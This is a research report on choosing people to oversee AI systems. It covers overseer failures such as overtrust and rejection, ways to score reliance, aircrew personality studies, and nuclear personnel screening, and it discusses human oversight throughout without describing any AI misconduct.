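# Choosing people to oversee AI: which traits predict overtrust, rejection, sabotage and mistreatment

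## What AI overseers do and four ways they can fail

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Radiologists do it when they check a program's reading of a scan, and programmers do it when they approve the commands that a coding assistant proposes. European Union law requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. An overseer is the person who monitors, approves, corrects or stops the system.

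Overseers fail often enough that researchers have studied the problem for decades, at first in cockpits and control rooms. Most remedies change the machine, the screen or the training. An organisation could in principle also test would-be overseers, much as airlines and air forces test would-be pilots and governments vet people who will handle weapons or secrets. Testing is useful only if lasting differences between people predict their behaviour with an AI system well enough to justify turning candidates away. In *AI-teaming*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) asked for studies of such differences to inform selection, which suggests that there was little evidence at the time.

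### Three kinds of oversight work

The simplest kind of oversight is approving single recommendations. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head for bleeding, highlights the suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist looks at the flag and the image, and if she thinks the tool is wrong, she overrides it and changes the report. She can err by failing to catch a bleed the tool missed or by dismissing a correct flag. She makes a separate decision on each scan, and somebody can later check whether it was right, so this kind of oversight is the easiest to score.

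It is harder to score how well people monitor an agent, an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer can approve each action, or let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage figures from Anthropic. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action in advance to watching the agent work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible,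 but the figures do not show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

An overseer who monitors an AI has to notice for herself when a decision is needed. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer picks up cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. They say the relevant information must be available, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly. Availability depends mostly on design, while noticing and interpreting depend partly on the person. Intervening also depends partly on the person, because it takes willingness as well as authority and skill. In their account, willingness includes how much risk she tolerates and how responsible she feels. If personality matters to oversight, it probably does so by affecting how people notice, interpret and intervene.

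The remaining kind of oversight is sharing a task with an AI teammate, a system that works with some independence. Schmutz and colleagues describe experiments with three-member crews that operate drones. Crews with an AI member coordinated and performed worse than all-human crews, even those made up of novices. Members of the mixed crews also offered each other less information and asked for less. An overseer on such a team has to do her own job while monitoring the AI's, and the AI can make a mistake because she didn't pass something on.

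In another study in the same review, participants said in interviews that having an AI on the team made communication difficult and hindered a shared understanding of the task. Their AI teammate was actually a human whom the experimenters had passed off as an AI, so the complaint came from what participants expected of an AI. People bring such expectations with them, though an expectation is not the same as a lasting trait.

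### The four failures

Overtrust is accepting AI output that is wrong. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Each session included one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic ran the study in support of a product change that hands most approvals to an automated check, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so the results may overstate how careless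 people are in their own work. Still, it is hard to attribute an 86% failure rate entirely to these limitations.

Rejection is the opposite of overtrust. The overseer refuses or ignores AI output that is right. Lee and See give the example of paper mills, where some operators would not use the automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Rejection draws less attention than overtrust because it seldom causes an accident such as a shipwreck. Instead, it leads to late diagnoses or sound warnings that nobody acts on.

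The same person can commit both overtrust and rejection in one afternoon, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. A radiologist who cannot tell an AI tool's good flags from its bad ones will accept some bad ones and dismiss some good ones, whatever her general attitude to computers.

Sabotage is deliberately damaging an AI system, its data or its work. An employee who fears for his job might feed a system false examples so that it learns badly, or secretly spoil its output so that managers give up on it. An overseer who openly halts a system because she sincerely believes it is dangerous is doing her job. If she is wrong, her mistake is rejection rather than sabotage, because she did not intend to do damage.

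Mistreatment is needless abuse or cruelty toward an AI system. Testers sometimes have to be hostile to a system to find its weak points, and that doesn't count as mistreatment. The definition describes the person's conduct and leaves open whether an AI system can be harmed by it. An employer might care about the conduct either way.

Overtrust and rejection are errors of judgement that every overseer sometimes makes, so it makes sense to count them per hundred decisions. Sabotage and mistreatment are deliberate, and most people may never commit either. A test that predicts overtrust or rejection therefore won't necessarily predict sabotage or mistreatment.

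*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which covers overtrust and the slack monitoring that results from it. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and corresponds to rejection. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, so that the human job becomes whatever the automation leaves over. This is unrelated to cruelty to a machine. The designers and managers may never operate the system themselves, but Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse among those who do, so an organisation that automates badly and then screens its overseers for carelessness may be testing the wrong people.

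### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following a machine's advice or letting it work without intervening. They also use the word "overtrust", but for an attitude: trust that exceeds what the system can do. A person can hold that attitude for years without accepting a wrong output, if the system happens not to produce one.

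How much people say they trust an adviser or a machine can differ from how much they rely on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which people reported high trust in automation but chose to work by hand, and others in which people reported low trust but still relied on a poor system, particularly when they were busy. This is a serious problem for screening overseers, because a trust questionnaire measures their attitude rather than the behaviour an employer needs to know about.

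The employer wants appropriate reliance, not just reliance. This means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so a person must be able to tell which it is and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found only 22 experimental studies that measured this objectively. They excluded studies that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, because agreement alone doesn't show whether someone used good judgement. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices and only two used people experienced in the field or with AI, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from people who do not oversee AI for a living.

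Schemmer and colleagues offer a strict way to measure it. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Cases where the two agreed from the start drop out, because they show nothing about reliance. Two scores remain:

- Relative AI reliance: among the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: among the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

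A perfect overseer scores 100% on both measures. In their experiment, 200 online volunteers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations from the AI, the volunteers switched to its correct advice in about 30% of the cases where they should have, and held firm against wrong advice in about 72%. The low first figure suggests that the second reflects a habit of sticking to one's first answer more than good judgement. But the experimenters had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time, and some stubbornness is reasonable with such an adviser.

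### Why the share of advice accepted is a poor score

An overseer's approval rate is close to useless as a measure of the overseer, although it is the easiest thing to count from a log. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show why in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, using an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who accepts 70% of its advice. Over ten yes-or-no decisions, that person gets all ten right by accepting the seven correct recommendations and overriding the three wrong ones, but only four right by accepting all three wrong ones and overriding three correct ones. Accepting 70% of the advice at random would give 58% correct decisions on average.

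Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests has the same weakness. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Only a known bad command showed how little the approvals meant.

Scoring overseers on accuracy is better than scoring them on how often they accept the AI's recommendations, but it can still lead to choosing the wrong person. Suppose two overseers review the same 100 AI recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Refusing a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision.

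| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 78 | 56 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 14 | 2 |
| Share of all advice accepted | 92% | 58% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 74 |
| Needless refusals | 2 | 24 |
| Cost, if an error passed costs 10 and a needless refusal 1 | 142 | 44 |

A makes 84 correct decisions and B makes 74, so a supervisor who looked at accuracy would promote A. The AI alone would score 80, which A beats and B does not. B accepted too little of the AI's advice to match it. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when an AI is 80% accurate, anyone who accepts less than 60% of its advice must be less accurate than the AI, no matter how well they choose what to reject.

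But A passes 14 errors and B passes 2. Suppose, for illustration, that a passed error (such as a missed bleed) does 10 units of harm and a needless refusal (such as a second look at a healthy scan) does 1. A's mistakes then do 14 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 142 units of harm, and B's do 2 × 10 + 24 × 1 = 44. B is the better overseer whenever a passed error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If the two are equally harmful, as they might be in sorting routine mail, A is better.

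How sure an overseer should be before accepting the AI's output also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If wrongly accepting an output is ten times as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, she should accept only when she thinks the chance that the AI is right is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors are equally harmful, anything above 50% is enough. Each overseer has to guess this threshold if the organisation hasn't said which errors it most wants to avoid.

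Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates the two things that differ between A and B. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice. One quantity is discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The other is response bias, a general leaning towards yes or no regardless of quality. Let H be the share of right recommendations that a person accepts and F the share of wrong ones, and let z convert a share into its position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 97.5% becomes 1.96). Then:

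discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For A, H is 97.5% and F is 70%, which gives a d′ of 1.44 and a c of −1.24. For B, H is 70% and F is 10%, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38. A negative c means a bias towards accepting recommendations, and a positive c means a bias towards refusing them. B looks slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but with only 20 wrong recommendations, a gap of that size could easily be luck. The gap in bias is far too large to be luck, so A and B differ mainly in how readily they accept recommendations.

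A trait such as general distrust of machines might well shift a person's bias, but it is much less obvious that it would improve her discrimination. An employer who selects distrustful people may find that they accept fewer of the AI's errors but needlessly reject much more of its advice, and that they judge advice no better than the applicants he turned down. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and also on the AI. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, leaning towards acceptance raises accuracy when the AI is better at the task than the person, and can lower it when the person is better, so a bias that suits one system may not suit its successor.

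### Traits, validity and the language of selection

A trait is a lasting tendency in how a person thinks, feels or acts, which psychologists usually measure by questionnaire. The best-known set is the Big Five: openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order, diligence and self-control), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and a readiness to cooperate) and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and upset). *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower trait, the propensity to trust other people, and quotes a typical questionnaire item: "I usually trust people until they give me a reason not to trust them." The paper adds that this propensity influences trust early on, while a person's judgement of the particular partner may eventually determine it. If the same holds for trust in machines, a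 trait measured at hiring could matter most in an overseer's first weeks. Tiredness and boredom are not traits. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command less often late in a session than early on, most likely because of the long run of requests they had already clicked through rather than a difference in character.

Validity is the correlation between a test score and the later behaviour the test is supposed to predict. A validity of 0 means the score is no help in predicting the behaviour, and 1 means it predicts the behaviour perfectly. A negative value means that high scorers do less of the behaviour. Squaring the validity gives the share of the differences between people's behaviour that the score accounts for, which is 1% at a validity of 0.1, 9% at 0.3 and 25% at 0.5. Validity also affects how often the higher scorer of two randomly drawn candidates will prove the better overseer.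 If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, this happens about 53% of the time at a validity of 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 67% at 0.5. Choosing between the two without a test would be right 50% of the time, so a validity of 0.1 is barely better than chance.

The base rate is the share of candidates who would show the failure if nobody screened them. It varies widely between failures. In Anthropic's study, 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command, while sabotage is presumably far rarer. The base rate limits how much any test can help, because when nearly everyone or almost nobody would fail, few candidates differ from the rest.

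A false positive is a candidate whom the test flags but who would not have failed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants would sabotage the system, and that a test flags eight of those ten along with a tenth of the other 990. It flags 107 people, and 99 of them are false positives. Honest people outnumber saboteurs by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If 300 of the 1,000 would fail, the same test would flag 310 people, of whom only 70 would be false positives. Parasuraman and Riley found the same problem in machines. Designers set alarms without considering how rare the danger is, the alarms go off falsely, and operators stop using them. Managers may stop using a screening test for the same reason.

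Employers use tests either to screen out candidates or to rank them. When screening out, an employer rejects the candidates who seem likely to fail badly and treats the rest as acceptable. When ranking, it hires the candidates with the best scores. Screening out suits sabotage, because the employer only needs someone who will not do it. Ranking is better suited to judging AI advice, because every overseer approves some errors and fewer is always better. A minimum score would be of little use there if most candidates fell below it, as most of Anthropic's testers would have.

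Ranking can also get some value out of a weak test if there are plenty of applicants. With a validity of 0.3, an employer who hires the top tenth gets overseers who perform on average about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) better than the applicants as a whole. If the employer has to hire the top half, the gain shrinks to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Screening out depends on how the few people at the bad end of the scale behave, and a validity figure can be a poor guide to them because it averages over everyone. A trait might make no difference across the ordinary range but a large difference at the extreme. Its correlation with performance would then be small, but a minimum score could still be worth having.

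## What aircrew studies found about personality and poor teamwork

Airline pilots have been overseeing one another for much longer than anyone has been overseeing AI. In a cockpit, one pilot flies while another watches the instruments, reads the checklists and is supposed to speak up when something looks wrong. Psychologists have studied how this monitoring fails since at least the 1970s. They have had an advantage over most researchers on AI oversight because they could put working professionals in a realistic simulator and watch how they handled serious problems.

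US accident investigators partly blamed a 1978 United Airlines crash on the captain, who did not accept what his junior colleagues told him, and the flight engineer, who did not press the point. According to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, researchers at a 1979 NASA workshop attributed the human errors behind most air crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. United started the first comprehensive American training course in 1981, and many other airlines followed. The courses, which came to be known as crew resource management (CRM), teach aircrews to communicate, cross-check and share decisions.

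Crew resource management (CRM) is based on the assumption that training can change how people treat each other at work. If poor teamwork comes partly from a captain's lasting personality traits, an airline might do better to choose different captains.

### Three kinds of captain in a simulator

In *Personality Factors in Flight Operations*, Chidester, Kanki and colleagues (1990) tested whether a captain's personality affects how well the crew performs. They had 23 crews of three (a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer) fly a Boeing 727 simulator for a day and a half at a NASA research centre in California. All 69 people crewed 727s for the same US airline and had already taken CRM training. The captains were 51 years old on average.

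The researchers chose crews by the captain's personality alone and assigned the other two members at random. They used questionnaires to sort the captains into three profiles, which have technical names in the original but amount to the following:

- Driven and warm: above the median for airline pilots on three of four scales, which cover goal orientation, warmth towards others, liking for a challenge and liking for hard work.
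- Hostile: above the median on arrogance and on nagging or complaining, and below it on warmth.
- Low-drive: above the median on submissiveness, and below it on three of five scales that mostly measure ambition and effort.

The low-drive captains stood out for how little they sought challenges and hard work. Their scores for complaining were about average for the sample, although Chidester and colleagues describe them as complainers.

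The crews flew five legs between Californian airports, three on the first day and two on the second. Legs one, two and four were fairly routine. On the third, from Sacramento to Los Angeles, the stabiliser trim (which balances the aircraft so that the pilot need not hold the nose up) moved without being commanded and then jammed. The autopilot stopped working, and whoever was flying had to pull back on the controls until landing. Then an oil-pressure warning came on for one engine, and the captain had to decide whether to shut it down or leave it idling in reserve.

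On the fifth leg, fog hid the runway at Sacramento, and a hydraulic system failed as each crew climbed away. The crews had to pick another airport in poor weather, crank the landing gear down by hand and work out a landing speed that wasn't in any manual. The checklists covered only part of each problem, so crew members had to talk to each other.

A retired airline captain with 30,750 flight hours sat in the simulator with each crew and rated it from 1 to 5 after every leg, without knowing which profile its captain had. Two other observers separately counted errors on videotapes of the two demanding legs, including an error only if both agreed on it. The retired captain then struck out 85 of the 998 errors, which he considered reasonable choices. The remaining errors ranged from a missed call-out to starting the wrong emergency checklist.

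| | Driven and warm | Hostile | Low-drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, leg 1 (routine) | 3.85 | 3.40 | 3.23 |
| Rating, leg 2 (routine) | 3.88 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| Rating, leg 3 (jammed stabiliser) | 3.95 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| Rating, leg 4 (routine, second day) | 4.37 | 3.79 | 3.12 |
| Rating, leg 5 (hydraulic failure) | 4.22 | 3.98 | 2.90 |
| Errors per day | 17.7 | 18.3 | 23.2 |

Crews with driven and warm captains got the highest rating on every leg. Crews with low-drive captains did badly on both demanding legs and made nearly a third more errors than the best group. This is an unusually large difference for a personality measure, and it appeared in both the expert's ratings and the error counts from the tapes.

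The captain's profile made no difference to how closely each crew held its flight path and speed on final approach. The simulator's computer recorded this, so it was the measure that depended least on human judgement. Chidester and colleagues say the result surprised them. Their explanation is that personality affects how a captain organises people and tasks, while holding a glide path is mostly individual skill. That is reasonable, although they offered it after seeing the result.

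### The trouble with the hostile captain

The study only partly supports the expectation that hostile captains are the dangerous ones. On the third leg, their crews were rated about as poorly as those of low-drive captains, but by the fifth their ratings had almost caught up with the best group's. Throughout, they made about as many errors as the best crews.

Chidester and colleagues think the low ratings picked up real communication problems that had not yet led to errors. A crew that has stopped cross-checking can still complete one flight without an error. Another possible explanation is that the observer disliked rude captains and marked down crews that were working well. The rise in ratings on the second day is some evidence for the researchers' view. If the observer had only been marking crews down for rudeness, the ratings should have stayed low unless the captains became more polite,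 and it seems unlikely that they all did so overnight.

Chidester and colleagues suspect that the junior crew members adapted. Airline crews often meet for the first time at the start of a trip, and the juniors wait for signals about how the captain wants things done. A warm captain quickly makes it clear that questions are welcome. With a hostile captain, the crew may need a day to learn what to expect, after which they can work around him. Crews with low-drive captains never made this adjustment, perhaps because there was less leadership to adjust to. This explanation is conjecture, since the study did not analyse what the crews said to each other. The researchers also expected the adjustment to hostile captains to fail eventually, and said they would worry about such people on long missions in submarines or space stations.

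If an airline had used these profiles to screen out hostile captains, its first-day ratings would have improved but errors would hardly have fallen. Screening out low-drive captains would have improved both. This matters when designing a test for overseers because hostility is easier to notice in an interview than a pleasant candidate's lack of effort.

There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on the study. Dividing 23 crews among three profiles leaves an average of seven or eight in each, so one or two terrible crews could shift a group's result. The researchers also left out captains who fitted none of the profiles, to make the groups as distinct as possible. That was sensible with so few crews, but many real applicants would fall between the profiles, and the differences among them would be smaller. Finally, the participants were volunteers, who made up 18% of the 394 pilots and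 flight engineers at the airline base. They had to give up two days off to be watched at work, so they probably didn't include the most difficult people at the base.

The NASA study also relied on a single observer, because for safety only one could ride in the simulator with the crew. Nobody could therefore check whether a second expert would have given similar ratings. The choice of evaluator can matter a lot. Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues (1990), in *How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?*, report that at one organisation that had trained its evaluators less systematically, a third of them used only two points of a five-point scale, and one gave all 32 of his crews the same mark. The retired captain in the NASA study at least used the scale. Because he rated every crew, any general harshness or generosity would have affected all three groups alike, though a preference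 for a certain style of captain would have affected them differently.

### Why earlier studies found so little

Before the NASA result, decades of research had mostly failed to connect pilots' personality with their performance. Chidester and colleagues attribute this to how the earlier studies measured performance, which was usually by whether a trainee finished flying school. Flying school mainly tests whether someone can learn to handle an aircraft, so finishing it is a poor guide to how they will treat a first officer years later.

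The timing of performance measurements may also hide the effect of personality. Chidester and colleagues cite 1986 research in which personality was much less closely related to performance during and soon after training than later. This may be because almost everyone makes an effort when the job is new and an instructor is grading every flight. Regular checks of working pilots come at a better time, but they are usually pass-fail and almost everyone passes, so they record few differences that a personality test could predict.

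A later, larger study of flying school, *Consistency of the Relations of Cognitive Ability and Personality Traits* (Carretta, Teachout and colleagues, 2014), compared Big Five scores with flying grades for 9,396 US Air Force trainees in primary training. All five correlations were close to zero. The largest was −0.064, for openness, so openness accounted for about 0.4% of the differences in grades. Conscientiousness, which employers tend to value in any job, correlated with grades at 0.031.

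The Air Force did not select pilots on personality, and although the trainees were more extraverted and less agreeable than average, their scores varied about as much as the general population's. The personality results therefore don't fit the common explanation that the organisation has already weeded out the bad scorers, leaving too little variation for the test to predict anything. That explanation does apply to intelligence in the same study. The trainees had an average IQ of about 120 and varied much less in IQ than the general population. The correlation between IQ and grades rises from 0.126 to 0.377 after corrections for this narrow range and for measurement error.

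The study has a different limitation. Only graduates received a final flying grade, so it leaves out trainees who dropped out or failed, and they may be the ones whose personality caused trouble. Studies that include them find somewhat stronger correlations with personality. Carretta and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). Hunter and Burke in 1994 found an average correlation of 0.10 between personality and success in flight training, and Martinussen in 1996 found 0.14. In 2010 Campbell and colleagues pooled 26 studies of military trainees and found correlations of −0.15 for neuroticism and 0.13 for extraversion, so calm and sociable trainees were slightly more likely to pass.

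An employer using a test with a validity of 0.15 would pick the better of two candidates about 55% of the time. Campbell and colleagues' figure for neuroticism strengthens to −0.25 after statistical corrections, but part of the correction assumes a questionnaire without measurement error, which no employer has. Hostility is no better a predictor. Carretta and colleagues cite a 1992 study of 509 Air Force trainees in which it correlated at −0.12 with completing the course.

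The flying-school studies measured something different than the NASA team did, so I don't think they can establish that personality hardly matters or that the NASA result was due to chance in a small sample.

The large studies graded individual trainees on their flying, while the NASA study looked at experienced crews handling an emergency together. The NASA study's outcome is more relevant here, but it covered only 23 crews, compared with thousands of people in the large studies. The large studies show that an employer should not expect a Big Five questionnaire to reveal who will learn a technical job well. An ability test is more likely to do so.

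### Pilots who rejected the training

Some pilots disliked crew resource management (CRM) training from the beginning, calling it "charm school" or an attempt to manipulate their personalities. Parts of the early courses had little to do with flying. In one popular exercise, airline crews ranked the supplies they would need if they were lost on the moon. Later courses focused on aviation and met less resistance, but some pilots still objected.

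Helmreich and colleagues measured it with a 25-item questionnaire on how a cockpit should be run, which staff answered before and after the course. Average attitudes moved in the intended direction. A minority moved the other way, which the researchers called the boomerang effect:

| Attitude scale | Airline staff (1,371) | Air Force staff (882) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | 2.8% | 10.9% |
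| Command responsibility | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Recognising the effects of stress | 14.9% | 16.8% |

Some of these reversals are probably noise, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice, and someone who starts near the top of a scale has more room to fall than to rise. But noise would not explain why those who reversed also rated the course as less useful and expected to change their behaviour less.

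The table also suggests that rejection depends on more than personality. Within the same airline, the share who reversed was more than five times as high for stress as for command responsibility. Many pilots may have welcomed hearing about teamwork but disliked being told that fatigue impairs them too. On the first two scales, the Air Force figures are about four and five times the airline's, which could reflect the course or the organisation as much as the people. The mix of people in the room also seems to matter, since different groups gave significantly different evaluations to the same instructors teaching the same material.

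Personality played some part. Helmreich and colleagues sorted the Air Force staff into three profiles much like those in the captain study. One group's average score on command responsibility fell after the course, and reversals were most common in that group. The researchers suggest that a course on open communication threatens people who lack the skills for it. If they are right, the people who most need the training are the most likely to react against it. Carretta and colleagues cite a 1991 study that found the same profiles in two samples of military pilots and again linked them to attitude change after training. These results come from questionnaires answered right after a course, and in 1990 nobody knew whether the reversals would last.

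By 1999 Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm were more pessimistic. They wrote that every airline had a small group of pilots who rejected CRM, that any chief pilot could name them, and that remedial training had not proved particularly effective. They gave no figures for the remedial training, so it is hard to know how much of it airlines had tried. They also found that pilots in general became less accepting of CRM over several years, even with refresher courses, so an airline that removed its few open rejecters would still have had to deal with declining acceptance among the rest.

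In 2024 a consultant, Dibble, gave a much higher estimate of the problem. He reported in *Building a Team* that more than 25% of over 350 people in business aviation had a questionnaire profile suggesting that they may become openly oppositional when an outsider gives them instructions. He offers this as an explanation of the boomerang effect. The sample included schedulers and cabin crew as well as pilots, and the questionnaire did not measure how anyone reacted to a course, so it would be unwise to treat a quarter of applicants as untrainable. Dibble's emphasis on outsiders still suggests a simple remedy, which is to have a respected colleague give the training. Helmreich and colleagues had likewise found that support from the airline's own senior pilots greatly affected whether crews accepted CRM at first.

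The main lesson for choosing AI overseers is that an applicant's answers before training do not reveal how she will respond to being told that she is prone to certain errors. An employer could run the training during a trial period and then see whether she checks the AI's work more carefully or less. That would measure her reaction directly instead of predicting it from a personality profile.

### Personality in other kinds of team

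Studies of teams outside the cockpit have found a somewhat stronger link between personality and performance. They usually compare a team's average score on a trait with how well the team performs. *Personality and team performance* (2006), a meta-analysis, found correlations of 0.24 for average agreeableness and 0.20 for average conscientiousness. Teams whose members differed widely in conscientiousness did worse (−0.24). The results for these two traits were similar in student and professional teams.

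In *Group Personality Composition and Performance in Military Service Teams*, Halfhill, Nielsen and colleagues linked the same two traits to performance ratings in 47 existing military teams. Supervisors gave better ratings to teams with higher average agreeableness and conscientiousness, and to teams whose lowest-scoring member scored higher on these traits. The second result fits the idea that one careless or quarrelsome person can harm a team's performance. But as in the NASA study, the outcome measure was someone's opinion, and supervisors may just enjoy dealing with agreeable teams.

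The setting also matters. *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance* (2007), another meta-analysis, found that personality had negligible effects in laboratory studies, where members' mental ability did predict performance. Strangers who work together for an hour have little time to irritate each other. Most experiments on people and AI are also short, so the same might apply to them. If personality affects oversight mainly through boredom or irritation that builds up over months, a laboratory session will miss the effect.

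These figures also overstate how well a test of one person would predict crew performance. Suppose a crew has three members whose scores are unrelated, and agreeableness affects performance only through the crew's average. A correlation of 0.24 for the average then implies a correlation of about 0.14 between one member's score and the crew's performance (0.24 divided by the square root of 3). The smaller number is more useful for planning because an employer hires one person at a time.

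A recent crew experiment found weak evidence of a pattern similar to the one in the NASA study. In *Team personality characteristics and performance in a simulated large-aircraft instrument control task*, Hui, Cheng and colleagues (2024) put 155 Chinese military medical students into 31 teams of five. Each student used a joystick to keep a pointer at zero, but moving it disturbed the others' dials, so the team had to coordinate. Teams with higher average scores for dominance, social boldness and vigilance did worse, and teams that cared more about rules did better.

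The students were men aged 17 to 19, and none was a pilot. Hui and colleagues tested 16 traits in four ways each, for a total of 64 correlations. About three of these would pass the usual significance test by chance alone, and they report ten. Some of the ten are probably real, but it is impossible to know which. In the questionnaire they used, "vigilance" means suspicion of other people's motives. An employer who read that vigilance harms teamwork would therefore be wrong to conclude that watchful people make bad overseers.

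### When the junior partner is an AI

A domineering captain is usually considered dangerous because he makes first officers hesitate to point out problems. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, found that first officers mostly used hints to raise concerns with captains, while captains used commands, even when the risk was high. A captain who snaps at people is likely to hear fewer and vaguer hints.

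Hostility may not stop an AI from giving warnings in this way. A program that flags a suspected bleed on a scan will flag it even if the radiologist was rude to it the day before. Hostility could still suppress a warning if the designers have built a system that defers to forceful users, but testing the system would reveal this more directly than testing the user's personality. The second-day recovery may not occur with an AI either. Junior officers seem to have learned how to work around a difficult captain, and an AI that does not adapt to its user would not do the same.

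This removes one reason to expect hostile people to be bad overseers. Another remains, because a captain must also listen when someone does speak up. An arrogant overseer might dismiss a correct warning from an AI as he would one from a first officer, or he might accept it more easily because he hasn't been shown up by a junior colleague. No crew in the aircrew studies had an AI member, so they don't show which is more likely.

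Poor teamwork remains just as much of a problem when several people work with an AI. Suppose an analyst notices that the AI has made a mistake, but her team leader is someone nobody likes to correct. The error then gets through because of how the two people deal with each other. Members of Schmutz and colleagues' drone crews shared less information once an AI joined, which suggests that such teams can't easily do with less communication. The evidence on captains is therefore much more relevant to choosing a team leader than to choosing someone who works alone checking an AI's output.

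The findings about low-drive captains probably apply to AI oversight better than those about hostile captains, because people can work hard at a problem, look for alternatives and check that a task was done without a human partner. Monitoring a system that is nearly always right may even take more self-motivation than flying, since there is less to do. This is an inference from a handful of crews, but it suggests testing whether people with low achievement motivation miss more AI errors after the first few weeks, when the novelty has worn off.

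Good delegation is harder to judge. In the NASA study, captains who were both driven and warm rated the demanding legs as less of a strain than their crews did. Chidester and colleagues could not tell whether these captains had delegated well or had a different idea of what counts as hard. Delegating to human colleagues is usually a strength. An overseer who readily delegates to an AI may also save herself effort, but whether that is good depends on how carefully she checks the AI's work.

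In 1990 Helmreich and colleagues suggested that the computer in a highly automated aircraft might take on the role of an "electronic crewmember", and that personality might affect how well pilots got on in such aircraft. They already had signs that some crews were reluctant to switch off automation even when it was plainly malfunctioning. This is a different failure from bullying a first officer, and a warm, cooperative captain might be no less prone to it.

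## What military and nuclear screening shows about sabotage and misconduct

Unlike most captains who run a crew badly, saboteurs intend harm. Organisations that handle nuclear weapons have the most reason to fear them. The US Department of Defense set up its Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s to keep unreliable people away from these weapons, and ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes rules that still apply. The programme is a useful model of how to organise screening, but it is much less useful as evidence that screening picks out the right people.

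### How the nuclear programme works

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, contains the rules. They cover military staff, civilians and contractors, and depend on how much damage a person in the job could do. Missile crews and the mechanics who modify warheads hold "critical" positions, which give them both access to nuclear weapons and technical knowledge of them. Crane operators and many armed guards hold "controlled" positions, which give them access without the technical knowledge. Cooks and clerks on the same base need no certification. Units must keep the number of certified positions to the minimum and review the list every year.

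A certifying official, usually a commander, decides whether to admit each candidate. The official reads the candidate's security investigation and personnel file, gets a medical opinion based on their health records, and interviews them in person. Candidates also take a drug test. They should be dependable and emotionally stable, with sound judgement and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

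The manual lists warning signs, such as dishonesty, unpaid debts, heavy drinking and misuse of computer systems, along with circumstances that might excuse them. Debts from a medical emergency, for example, count for less than debts from gambling. The official then makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment". The manual does not require a personality questionnaire.

Screening continues for as long as the person holds the job. Supervisors must observe certified staff often, and everyone in the programme must report anything about themselves or a colleague that might affect reliability. Staff agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and people who work on nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests.

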